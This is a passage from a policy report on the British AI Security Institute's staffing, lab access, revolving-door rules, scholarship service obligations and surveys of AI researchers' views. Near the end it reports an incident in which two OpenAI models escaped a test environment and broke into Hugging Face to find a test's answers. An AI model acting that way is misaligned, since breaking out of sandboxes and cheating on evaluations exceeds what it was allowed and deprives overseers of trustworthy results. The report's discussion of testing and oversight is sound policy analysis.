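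Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software, Inspect (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The software has spread more widely than AISI's staff could, and it gives Britain some say in what testers look for, even where Britain has no authority.

The advice to ministers is mostly private, but AISI published one recent example, a letter about the risks of advanced AI that it sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. In one passage, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate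 with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

So AISI's judgement can reach the head of government within a day. But neither of the letter's two signatories has a background in AI research. De Zoete is a founder and adviser, and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, spent the previous decade in government departments. They presumably relied on their technical staff. With Leung and Irving stepping back, AISI needs new people who can explain this research to ministers directly. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement is for someone with a significant body of frontier AI research to lead the institute alongside its director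 and advise ministers.

### Access by agreement

AISI can test unreleased models only because the companies let it. It has access agreements with the major developers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would require legislation. It also has no regulatory power, so it can't block a release based on its test results.

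The White House hold of autumn 2026 showed how fragile this arrangement is. The American government asked the labs to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, a delay that hiring better staff would not have shortened. Such a delay matters, since AISI's Mythos findings were useful partly because they appeared within six days.

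It is less clear how much the labs tell AISI about how they build their models. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train and create the leading models, but the institute says that its collaborations give it privileged access to the companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but withhold the details of training. In that case, AISI's staff could discover that a model behaves dangerously without being able to find out why. Former lab employees would then be especially useful because they could make informed guesses.

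AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish a method for extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often a lab changed or delayed a model because of a test.

### The American and European bodies

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, just over a ninth of AISI's yearly budget. At AISI's top rate for technical staff, that would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for computing or other expenses. The centre doesn't appear to publish a current headcount or pay scale, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny.

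Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

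AISI is probably a safer employer for researchers than the American centre. The centre could become more secure if Congress passes a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Staff who report to the White House may also have more influence over American labs than AISI's staff ever will, because their government can restrict what those labs do, but they have less independence. AISI has also had close ties to a national leader, since Leung advised the prime minister while she worked there, but it has continued to publish.

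In 2025 the two governments agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. This could help British testers learn from the country where most frontier labs are headquartered, although an exchange is harder to arrange with a partner whose own staff are changing jobs.

The European AI Office offers safety researchers a different kind of job from AISI, because it has legal powers while AISI has to rely on goodwill. It attracted Jan Brauner, the AI safety researcher among the Oxford alumni. The number of technical safety specialists on its staff and their pay are much less clear than at AISI, so the two can't be compared fairly as employers.

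### The revolving door

Critics worry about officials who leave to work for the companies they used to oversee. In The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argues that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Clifford helped build the taskforce that became AISI and was later the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, while continuing to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that licenses Anthropic's technology.

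A government department had reviewed Clifford's overlapping roles at ARIA and Anthropic and approved them, on condition that he stay out of any ARIA business that could create a conflict. He announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, following criticism from senior MPs. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. Sunak, who created AISI, has also taken a paid role at Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* concerns that role.

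Neither man was a safety researcher. For ordinary staff, the main safeguard is the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. The rules apply to senior staff for two years after they leave, and to middle and junior grades for one year. Most officials need permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the employer in their last two years of service. That would cover many AISI testers who wanted to join a lab. The department can impose a waiting period, restrict lobbying or advise against the move, and former officials may never use privileged information from their time in government.

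The conditions vary a good deal. DSIT published its advice on six senior officials who left in 2025, two of whom went to Anthropic. A deputy director for international AI policy had to avoid contact with the government for three months and accept a one-year limit on lobbying, though she could work on an existing agreement between Anthropic and the government. A head of AI engineering started at Anthropic the day after he left, with no specific restriction on lobbying. None of the four officials in DSIT's records for early 2026 went to a frontier lab (DSIT, 2026).

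None of these ten people had a job title that mentioned AISI. This is weak evidence that its staff rarely go to labs, because departments publish their advice only for senior grades, and many AISI researchers may be below that level. Oversight below the most senior levels has also been limited. The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments apply the rules there only in September 2026.

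Former testers know which dangerous abilities the government looks for and how it tests for them, and a lab could use that knowledge to prepare a model to pass. Rules on lobbying don't address this. The ban on using privileged information forbids it, but would be very hard to enforce against someone who remembers how the tests work. A tester who hopes for a job at a lab might also go easy on its models. AISI's published work is evidence against this, since it regularly reports serious gaps in every leading model.

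The counterargument is that people also move from the labs into government. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from DeepMind, and without such people AISI would know much less about the systems it tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining, he sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose enormously. A long ban on returning to industry would fall hardest on people with 24-month appointments, who need another job soon and have skills that few employers outside the labs will pay for. Many of them would probably never join. The rules already allow for this to some extent by treating a return to a former profession as less risky.

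On present evidence, the reply is more convincing for researchers than for officials who made policy. The people known to have moved to Anthropic include a policy official and a former prime ministerial adviser. Their new jobs involve dealing with governments, where inside knowledge and contacts are most useful to a company. For testers, a short waiting period and a ban on helping their new employer prepare for AISI's tests would address the risk specific to their work while still letting them take the job. AISI could also publish, without naming anyone, how many technical staff leave each year and what kinds of employer they join.

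## Grant terms: what funders ask in return

A tester who leaves AISI for a lab still has some legal duties, such as the ban on using privileged information, while a doctoral student who joins the same lab after a British studentship has almost none. Governments can ask for more, and schemes in the United States, Singapore and China require graduates to work for the state or return home. One of the American schemes expanded in 2026 to cover the security of AI systems.

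### Britain's standard terms

UKRI's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Training Grant* (October 2025) are an agreement between UKRI and the university. The student isn't a party to it, so UKRI can't use it to make demands of her directly. The university has to pass on any duties that concern her, for instance in its studentship offer.

UKRI makes the university responsible for deciding who owns intellectual property. Everyone involved should make reasonable efforts to use the results to benefit society and the economy. In individual cases, UKRI can keep ownership itself and have an invention exploited for the national benefit. If a student built a tool that detects deception in language models and UKRI kept the rights, a lab that hired her would need permission to use it. But this is a reserve power, and it covers only work from the studentship, not what she later builds at the lab.

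Students must publish their results in line with normal academic practice. UKRI expects the full thesis to be public within 12 months of the degree, though a university can allow a slight delay for commercial reasons. Other funders cannot add terms that conflict with these. This rule probably stops a company that pays part of a studentship from keeping the thesis secret permanently.

Reporting is the only duty that clearly continues after a student graduates. Students must enter the outputs, outcomes and impacts of their research in an online system for "some years" after the studentship ends. The terms don't specify how many years or require students to name their employer. UKRI could use the same system to build the alumni records that its training centres lack.

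The security clauses mostly apply during the grant. Universities must run checks before recruiting a student or starting a collaboration, and must comply with the laws on export control, foreign influence and sensitive investments. UKRI suspends the grant if a university breaks these laws. Export-control law can still apply to a graduate later, but it applies equally to people who paid for their own doctorates.

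A student who quits may have to return money she received in advance, and the university must cover whatever it can't recover. A student who finishes owes nothing, wherever she goes next, and UKRI doesn't take money back from the university if she moves abroad. The terms are much stricter about accounts. If a university hasn't filed its final expenditure statement within three months of the grant's end, UKRI takes back 20% of the money spent, and after six months it takes back everything.

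Students must also live in the UK for most of their studies, but this requirement ends with the degree. The standard terms require universities to have policies on research ethics and to open their whistleblowing procedures to doctoral students, but they contain nothing specific to AI safety. Individual research councils can add conditions to particular grants, so a CDT may have to teach things that an ordinary training grant doesn't cover.

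### An American fellowship and AISI's grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds some doctoral students individually through its Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which in recent years has paid $37,000 a year for three years. Fellows must study at an American university and report on their progress each year, but they owe no service afterwards. Federal patent law also bars agencies from claiming rights in inventions made on fellowships awarded mainly for education, so NSF fellows are freer than UKRI students in this respect.

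AISI's alignment fund pays for research projects rather than degrees. It supports researchers in several countries, so requiring them to work in Britain would exclude many of its intended recipients. AISI's influence is clearest when it chooses what to fund. For example, paying for Richard Willis's postdoc on AI assistants shaped his research for the length of the project, but it gives AISI no say in his next job.

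### A scholarship repaid in work

In February 2026 NSF renamed and widened CyberCorps, a scholarship scheme that has trained cybersecurity staff for the American government since 2001. The CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service now also covers the security and resilience of AI systems themselves. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service* sets out its terms.

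Applicants must be US citizens or permanent residents, study full time in an AI or cybersecurity programme at undergraduate, master's or doctoral level, and agree to a background investigation. For up to three years, the scholarship covers tuition and fees and pays a stipend of $27,000 a year for undergraduates or $37,000 for graduate students, plus $6,000 a year for expenses such as conferences and equipment.

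In return for CyberCorps funding, graduates must work in the AI or cybersecurity mission of a government organisation for at least as long as their scholarship lasted. They have 18 months to start and five years to finish, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). The programme aims to place at least 70% of scholars in the executive branch of the federal government. Most of the others can work for state, local or tribal governments or federally funded research centres, and up to 10% can teach at participating universities.

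A scholar who doesn't complete the service must repay the money, less a share for any service she has done. If she doesn't repay it, it becomes a federal student loan, with interest from the date of the award. NSF can postpone the obligation, for example for further study, and can cancel it in cases of death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. The scholar must prove each year that she is in a qualifying job until she has finished the service.

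The scheme also sets part of the scholars' coursework. Those who focus on AI take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, and those who focus on cybersecurity do the reverse. The older scheme had already paid for six new courses on AI and security, one of them called "AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications".

NSF announced the first awards on 28 July 2026, according to MeriTalk. They went to 14 universities and would total $35 million if each received the maximum of $2.5 million. Judging by the project titles NSF lists, most of the programmes would train cybersecurity staff to use AI. Only a few clearly concern the security of AI itself, such as Vanderbilt University's programme in "Secure and Trustworthy AI". Many of the scholars may therefore count as safety experts only under a broad definition. These programmes are too new to have results, so the evidence on whether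 the bargain works comes from the older scheme.

### How many scholars serve

The biennial report gives a placement rate of 95.3% (4,724 of 4,959 graduates) as of October 2025. This excludes another 410 graduates who were still looking for a job and had not reached the 18-month limit. Including them lowers the rate to about 88%. Excluding them is reasonable, since some new graduates are always looking, but 410 is roughly the number of people the scheme admitted each year before 2025.

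Another 170 graduates, about 3.4%, were in repayment, as were 123 people who had left without a degree. These figures combine people who chose to repay with those who couldn't find a suitable job, so the share of graduates who chose to repay must be lower than 3.4%.

Some evidence suggests that scholars stay longer than they have to. In a survey reported by NSF of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, about 52% had spent at least three years in their first position, the longest a normal obligation can last. Scholars who left government quickly may have been less likely to answer. But the survey may also understate how long people stayed in government, because it counts moving to a different post at the same agency as leaving the first position.

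The scheme has so far done little to help test frontier models. Only about 3.5% of its graduates since 2018 earned doctorates. About 42% of all placements were in the Defense Department, now the Department of War. Over 24 years, 72 people went to the Commerce Department, where the American testing centre was set up.

### When the jobs disappeared

The bargain depends on the government having jobs to offer, and in 2025 many of them disappeared. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue 'mass deferment' of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reports that agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began cancelling job offers to CyberCorps scholars in February. A hiring freeze and a government shutdown made government jobs even harder to find.

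The scholars carry the risk when this happens, because they have to find their own jobs, according to NSF's *FAQ*. Those who don't find one can end up with six-figure debts. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that more than 200 students organised to seek a solution. Several told CyberScoop that they regretted joining, and one had become less optimistic about working for the government at all.

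In November 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced plans for a "mass deferment" of the deadlines and said that no scholars had been sent to repayment. OPM presumably meant scholars caught by the hiring freeze, since NSF's figures show 170 graduates in repayment. In CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*, an organiser of the student group replied that deferments would do little because the main obstacle was the campaign against federal hiring.

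More time doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, promised paid summer internships to 100 scholars in December 2025, then cancelled them in April because its parent department had lost its funding. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* described a growing backlog of graduates without placements.

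Some of the difficulty is unrelated to the cuts. The Center for Data Innovation's *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key* (2026) attributes it to slow hiring, job advertisements that don't match what scholars have learned, and a lack of guidance on how to classify AI security jobs. The lack of guidance could delay the new scheme even if hiring recovers. Meanwhile, the government now requires new entrants to the older programmes to explain how they will gain skills that combine AI and cybersecurity, under guidance described in Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026).

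### Bonds and return rules elsewhere

Singapore has used scholarship bonds for decades to staff its civil service. Its Public Service Commission pays for promising students to attend university, often abroad, and in return they work in the public service for four to six years, depending on where they studied. Anyone who breaks the bond must repay the cost with interest. Singapore has also subsidised the fees of foreign students who agree to work for a Singapore-based employer for three years after graduating. A multinational's Singapore office can qualify, so a graduate can meet this condition by working at a foreign lab's office there.

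The China Scholarship Council, a government body that pays for Chinese students to study abroad, has long required them to return to China for two years afterwards. Those who don't must repay the scholarship and pay a penalty. The rule doesn't cover the many Chinese doctoral students in American computer science departments who live on university assistantships instead, which helps to explain why most of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions. Scholarship holders can choose their employer when they return, so they could satisfy the rule by joining a Chinese AI company.

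United States immigration law requires some exchange visitors to spend two years in their home country before they can get permanent residence or certain work visas. The rule covers visitors whose exchange was paid for by the American government or their own, and some whose skills their home country has said it needs. Unusually, the host country enforces the return. But visitors can apply for waivers, and the rule doesn't block the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which suits a well-published AI researcher. In December 2024 the State Department also removed China, India and many other countries from the list of countries that need their visitors' skills, so the rule now applies to fewer people.

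The table compares the main conditions. A dash marks something that isn't part of the scheme's basic bargain.

| Scheme | Service afterwards | Residence | Openness | Reporting | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI training grant | None | In the UK for most of the degree | Publish results; thesis normally public within 12 months | Research outcomes, for some years after the studentship | None specific to AI |
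| NSF graduate fellowship | None | Study at an American university | Acknowledge NSF in publications | Yearly, during the fellowship | None specific to AI |
| CyberAICorps | Government work for at least the length of the scholarship | – | – | Yearly proof of employment until service ends | Courses in AI and cybersecurity |
| Singapore public service scholarship | Four to six years in the public service | – | – | – | – |
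| China Scholarship Council | – | Two years in China afterwards | – | Progress reports while abroad | – |
| US two-year rule | – | Two years in the home country before certain visas | – | – | – |

### Evidence from medicine

Nobody appears to have evaluated a service obligation for AI researchers, but there are many studies of such obligations for doctors. American states have long paid for medical training in exchange for work in places that are short of doctors. Like AI researchers, these doctors could often earn much more from private employers elsewhere.

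Donald Pathman and colleagues (2004) compared these state programmes in *Outcomes of States' Scholarship, Loan Repayment, and Related Programs for Physicians*. About two-thirds of students who took scholarships completed their service, as did about 45% of those who took loans they could repay in either work or money. Presumably many of the other borrowers repaid in money. The completion rate was about 93% in programmes for doctors who had finished or nearly finished training, such as programmes that paid off existing debts.

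The timing probably explains much of the difference. A first-year student signs up before she knows what speciality she will choose, whom she will marry or what other jobs she could get, whereas a qualified doctor who agrees to work in a particular town already knows these things. The programmes for qualified doctors may also attract people who would have taken the job anyway, in which case a high completion rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved.

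*Financial Incentives for Return of Service in Underserved Areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviews 43 studies of return-of-service programmes. Participants were more likely than others to work in underserved areas later on, but the studies couldn't rule out that they were already more inclined to do so.

CyberCorps has a far better record than the state scholarships, with only 3.4% of graduates in repayment. But most of its scholars have bachelor's or master's degrees in cybersecurity, so the result may not hold for people with doctorates in machine learning, whom companies pay much more.

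### Would obligations work for AI safety?

The case for obligations is that taxpayers would get something definite for their money. A government institute would have a steady supply of recruits who had already passed security checks. Some people would also discover a career they hadn't thought of. Several CyberCorps students told CyberScoop that they hadn't considered government work before the scholarship, so for them the obligation may have changed where they went to work.

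One objection is that obligations put off the best applicants, and supervisors' opinions don't settle whether they do. In an NSF survey, 72% of supervisors thought CyberCorps graduates were better than other employees in similar posts. But those other employees had also accepted government jobs and pay, so the comparison leaves out anyone who turned the scholarship down and went to a company.

For doctoral students, the objection looks stronger. CyberAICorps pays the same $37,000 stipend as NSF's ordinary fellowship, which has no service obligation. A student who could get either would choose CyberAICorps only if she wanted to work for the government anyway or valued its extra benefits. This may be one reason so few of its scholars take doctorates. CSET suggests the scheme could be missing an opportunity if the government badly needs people with cybersecurity PhDs. The citizenship rule also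 excludes many candidates, because most new computing doctorates in the United States go to people on temporary visas.

Rich employers could also buy graduates out. The stipend and allowance for three years of graduate study come to $129,000. If tuition cost $30,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), the total would be $219,000 before interest. An AI researcher at the 90th percentile of pay in American industry would earn that in about five months. A lab that wanted someone badly enough could cover it with a signing bonus.

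Some graduates would still feel bound by their promise. One CyberCorps student considering a private job to pay off the loan felt guilty because they had agreed to work for the government, and worried about the effect on their university. A larger penalty would stop more buy-outs but would also fall on people who couldn't find a government job.

Obligations also limit people's freedom by tying them to a job that the government can change. In the United States, one student told CyberScoop that several classmates who had signed up for cybersecurity were moved to immigration work during their internships. Someone who objects to such work on moral grounds has to choose between doing it and taking on a large debt. That is an odd position for safety researchers, because the public might want them to be willing to refuse an order.

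If Britain imposed a broad service obligation, it would quickly run out of jobs for graduates to fill. If each of the 230 or so students who enter the newest AI training centres every year owed two years' work, about 460 graduates would need government posts at any one time, over four times AISI's technical staff. Many would end up in jobs unrelated to their training, or in the same position as the American scholars.

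A requirement to work in Britain for two years would be easier to meet, since the London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably count. It would keep graduates in the country and paying tax, but would do nothing to keep them in public research.

The medical evidence favours a smaller scheme for people ready to start work. For example, AISI could offer to pay off the student loans of researchers who complete one of its 24-month appointments. They would know what the job was before agreeing to it, and the government would pay only for posts that existed. Any scheme that recruits students earlier should cancel the debt if the government has no suitable job for them, as some of the CyberCorps students proposed. On the evidence so far, the objections are strong enough that a general obligation on publicly funded AI students would be a mistake.

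### Why a rule about jobs doesn't set a lab's norms

Suppose a service obligation worked perfectly, and a new PhD graduate spent three years testing models for the American government before joining a frontier lab. During that time, the lab would hire someone else, and nothing in her scholarship would affect what it tested or when it released a model. Once she joined, she would be an ordinary employee with no duty to the people who paid for her degree.

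If obligations became common, labs could also recruit more people who had none, including graduates who paid for their own training or trained in another country. Fewer of the people the funding country trained might then work in labs early in their careers. That could reduce the country's influence, if moves to labs put safety expertise where decisions are made.

Openness rules can reach a lab more directly. Once a thesis on how to catch a model that behaves well only during tests is published, every lab and government tester can read it, even if its author never works for any of them. But labs don't have to act on it. Required courses have a similar weakness, since they can teach a graduate how to test a model without giving her any say over whether her employer delays a release.

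A funder that wants a lab to behave differently would do better to put conditions on the lab. UKRI can already do this on a small scale, because it requires universities to include national security clauses in every collaboration agreement on a training grant. It could also require partner companies to publish the results of any safety tests that students help run. Such a clause would cover only the shared project, and a lab that disliked it could decline to partner.

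## Surveys, open letters and career histories: do researchers carry norms with them?

Grant conditions rarely bind graduates who have joined a lab, so any influence a funding country keeps through them would have to come from habits and opinions they formed during training. Management scholars have found that scientific training can leave lasting habits, though they studied patents and career plans rather than AI safety. Surveys also show that AI researchers in universities and companies disagree on some questions, but it is much harder to show that they disagree because of where they trained or who paid for their training.

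### Habits that outlast a doctorate

Bercovitz and Feldman, in *Academic Entrepreneurs*, tracked 1,780 faculty members at the medical schools of Duke and Johns Hopkins. The schools had recently taken up technology transfer, in which researchers report inventions so that the university can patent and license them. Whether someone took part depended partly on the norms of the institution where they had trained, and also on what their leaders and colleagues similar to them did.

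Colleagues at the same school had trained in different places, which makes it easier to separate the effect of training from that of the current workplace. Separating training from personality is harder, because a student who already wanted to commercialise her research may have picked a university known for it, and might have patented her inventions later regardless of what she learned there.

Bercovitz and Feldman concluded that personal attributes matter, but that their effect depends on the local work environment. If labs are similar, a graduate who learned to publish unwelcome test results would be more likely to keep doing so under managers who did the same. Some of the faculty members also adopted the new practice only symbolically. A lab's staff could likewise complete every required safety review without letting one delay a release.

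In *Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Applications in Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI start-ups, Chattopadhyay (2023) expects people with doctorates who take industry jobs to adopt industry's norms, especially as they spend more time there. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, and it concerns how people choose and solve problems, which may change more easily than their views about risk.

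Companies might also attract people whose attitudes differ from the start. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about how much they valued independence, publishing, recognition from other scientists and basic research. Those who preferred a career in industry tended to value these things less. Since they were still students, a later employer could not have caused the difference.

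That survey couldn't show whether the doctorate itself had changed anyone. Roach and Sauermann later came closer to testing this by surveying 854 PhD students at 39 American universities at the start of their studies in 2010 and again in 2013. BioTechniques reported that 80% were interested in an academic career at first. Three years later, 55% still were and another 5% had become interested, for a total of 60%. A shortage of academic jobs didn't cause the decline, according to Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*.

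Because the same people answered twice, we know that many of them changed their minds, usually by turning away from academia. We don't know whether their training caused this, since people of the same age outside universities might also have revised their plans. If publicly funded training does have a lasting effect on AI researchers, it may make some of them keener to join a company.

### University and company researchers compared

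Two large surveys make it possible to compare AI researchers by employer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies to a survey sent to 99,516 published AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted between August and October 2024 with a response rate of 12%.

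| View | At universities | At companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 55% | 63% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
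| Hype is my greatest worry about AI | 4% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

University and company respondents differ most clearly in their trust in companies, with a gap of 21 percentage points. About 670 of the American respondents worked at universities and 210 at companies, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. Chance could more easily produce the 8-point gap on government regulation, where McClain and colleagues describe the two groups' views as similar.

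Most of the gaps O'Donovan and colleagues found are small. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also slightly more likely to name hype as their greatest worry, which is odd if companies simply teach their staff to believe in the product. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't break that answer down by employer.

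Few researchers worry most about catastrophe. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their one greatest worry, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The differences they report between sectors include neither worry. Beliefs about the technology seem to matter more than sector. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The survey didn't define AGI, but people generally use the term for AI that can do most things a person can.

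Answers to some questions also differed more by gender than by employer. In the American survey, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. That gap of 27 points compares with 8 points between company and university staff. A difference between two workplaces may therefore partly reflect the mix of men and women who work there.

Neither survey reports where respondents trained or who funded them. O'Donovan and colleagues came closest to a national comparison when they compared researchers working in Britain with the others and found no substantial difference on any major issue. This is some evidence against a distinctively British outlook on AI that graduates could take with them, although people who work in Britain may have trained elsewhere.

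Smaller studies of specialists don't fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk and lists their regions and types of employer. Only nine worked at frontier companies, so each answer would move that group's result by 11 percentage points. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted 111 respondents into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals.

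Low response rates make all of this less certain. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were 4.3% of those invited. Lab employees with strict confidentiality agreements may have been especially reluctant to answer. Both large surveys also date from 2024, so they don't reflect how lab staff reacted to the security incidents of 2026.

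### Explanations other than training

A gap between universities and companies can appear even if everyone had the same training and nobody's opinions ever change. Suppose that 100 people finish the same doctoral programme, and that 55 of them distrust AI companies while 45 trust them. Nine of the distrustful graduates join companies, as do 15 of the trusting ones. These figures are invented, but the result is realistic:

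| Invented example | Distrust AI companies | Trust AI companies | Share who distrust them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a company | 9 | 15 | 38% |
| Stay at a university | 46 | 30 | 61% |

This is almost exactly the gap that McClain and colleagues found, 39% to 60%. It arises because trusting graduates are twice as likely to take a company job. Real graduates probably also choose partly based on trust, since few people want to work for an industry they consider irresponsible.

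Pay could produce a similar gap after people arrive. Someone who earns several times a professor's salary and owns shares in her employer has good reasons to think well of the industry. Staff might also think better of it because they see careful safety work that outsiders don't, or because people tend to agree with their colleagues.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about the divide. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of 182 invited people about AI systems that could take over AI research and speed up their own development. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

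Everyone at a frontier lab had thought about this possibility and said it came up regularly at work. The academics were more sceptical, and several had given it little thought. One PhD student said that people in universities who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher believed that academics avoided the subject partly because they feared losing funding. If that is right, dependence on grants could discourage students from studying a risk that lab staff discuss freely.

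Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. Lab staff pointed out that "deep believers" often leave academia to join labs, a selection effect, and that people inside labs have watched earlier predictions of a slowdown fail. Sceptics replied that the need to please investors gives labs an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. Academics also described a culture that rewards criticism.

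Ten of the 25 came through referrals or professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. But they complicate the idea that publicly trained researchers bring caution into companies, because the people at labs were generally more worried about this danger than the academics were. A graduate who kept her professors' views might arrive at a lab less concerned about it than her new colleagues. Interviewees described similar scepticism in Britain and Germany, though Field and colleagues call their evidence on national differences speculative.

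A better test would follow the same people over time, as Roach and Sauermann did. Researchers could survey AI doctoral students shortly before they graduate, record who funded them and in which country, and repeat the survey after three years of work. If future lab employees already differed from their classmates before graduating, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If their answers changed after they joined a lab, the workplace would be a likelier cause. To isolate the effect of the funding country, researchers would also need to compare graduates from several countries who did similar work at the same lab.

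### What lab staff have asked for

Open letters are the most visible way lab employees have acted on their opinions. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent staff from criticising the company over risks, and to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

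The month before the letter, OpenAI had told former employees that it wouldn't enforce its non-disparagement terms, so the letter didn't cause that concession. Two of the letter's outside supporters, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did much of their research at Canadian universities, but neither worked at a lab by then. None of the letter's requests concerned how anyone's training had been funded.

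A far larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", arguing that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

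*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. These numbers don't show which company's staff were keenest, because the companies differ greatly in size. By September there were more than 1,300 signers, according to Fortune (2026).

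The letter's signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. SmarterX reports that both companies also backed the letter with official statements, so it was not a revolt by ordinary researchers. Junior staff may have helped persuade their leaders to support it, but the leaders may equally have made it safe for junior staff to sign.

The letter's effect on the labs is also uncertain. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter. On the same day, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed OpenAI's pause, which covered only part of its frontier work, to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in seems more likely to be the main cause at OpenAI, which had good reason to stop and investigate even without the letter. Axios also reported that the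 US Treasury opposed a pause because China wouldn't join one. That objection doesn't address the letter's request, which was for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible.

The letter's list of signers gives names, job titles and employers, but not whether their training was publicly funded. Someone could look up the doctoral theses of the 867 people who had signed by name by the end of the first day, but not those of the 267 who signed anonymously. They would also need the same information about similar colleagues who didn't sign. If 40% of the signers had received public funding, for example, that would suggest an effect of training only if the share among those colleagues was clearly lower.

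### Shane Legg and Jan Leike

Thesis acknowledgements sometimes include details that surveys and open letters leave out. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, for two grants that paid for his research, and added that many funding agencies were unwilling to support such "blue-sky research". Legg is a New Zealander who took his doctorate at the University of Lugano, so he counts as a researcher trained by a foreign government.

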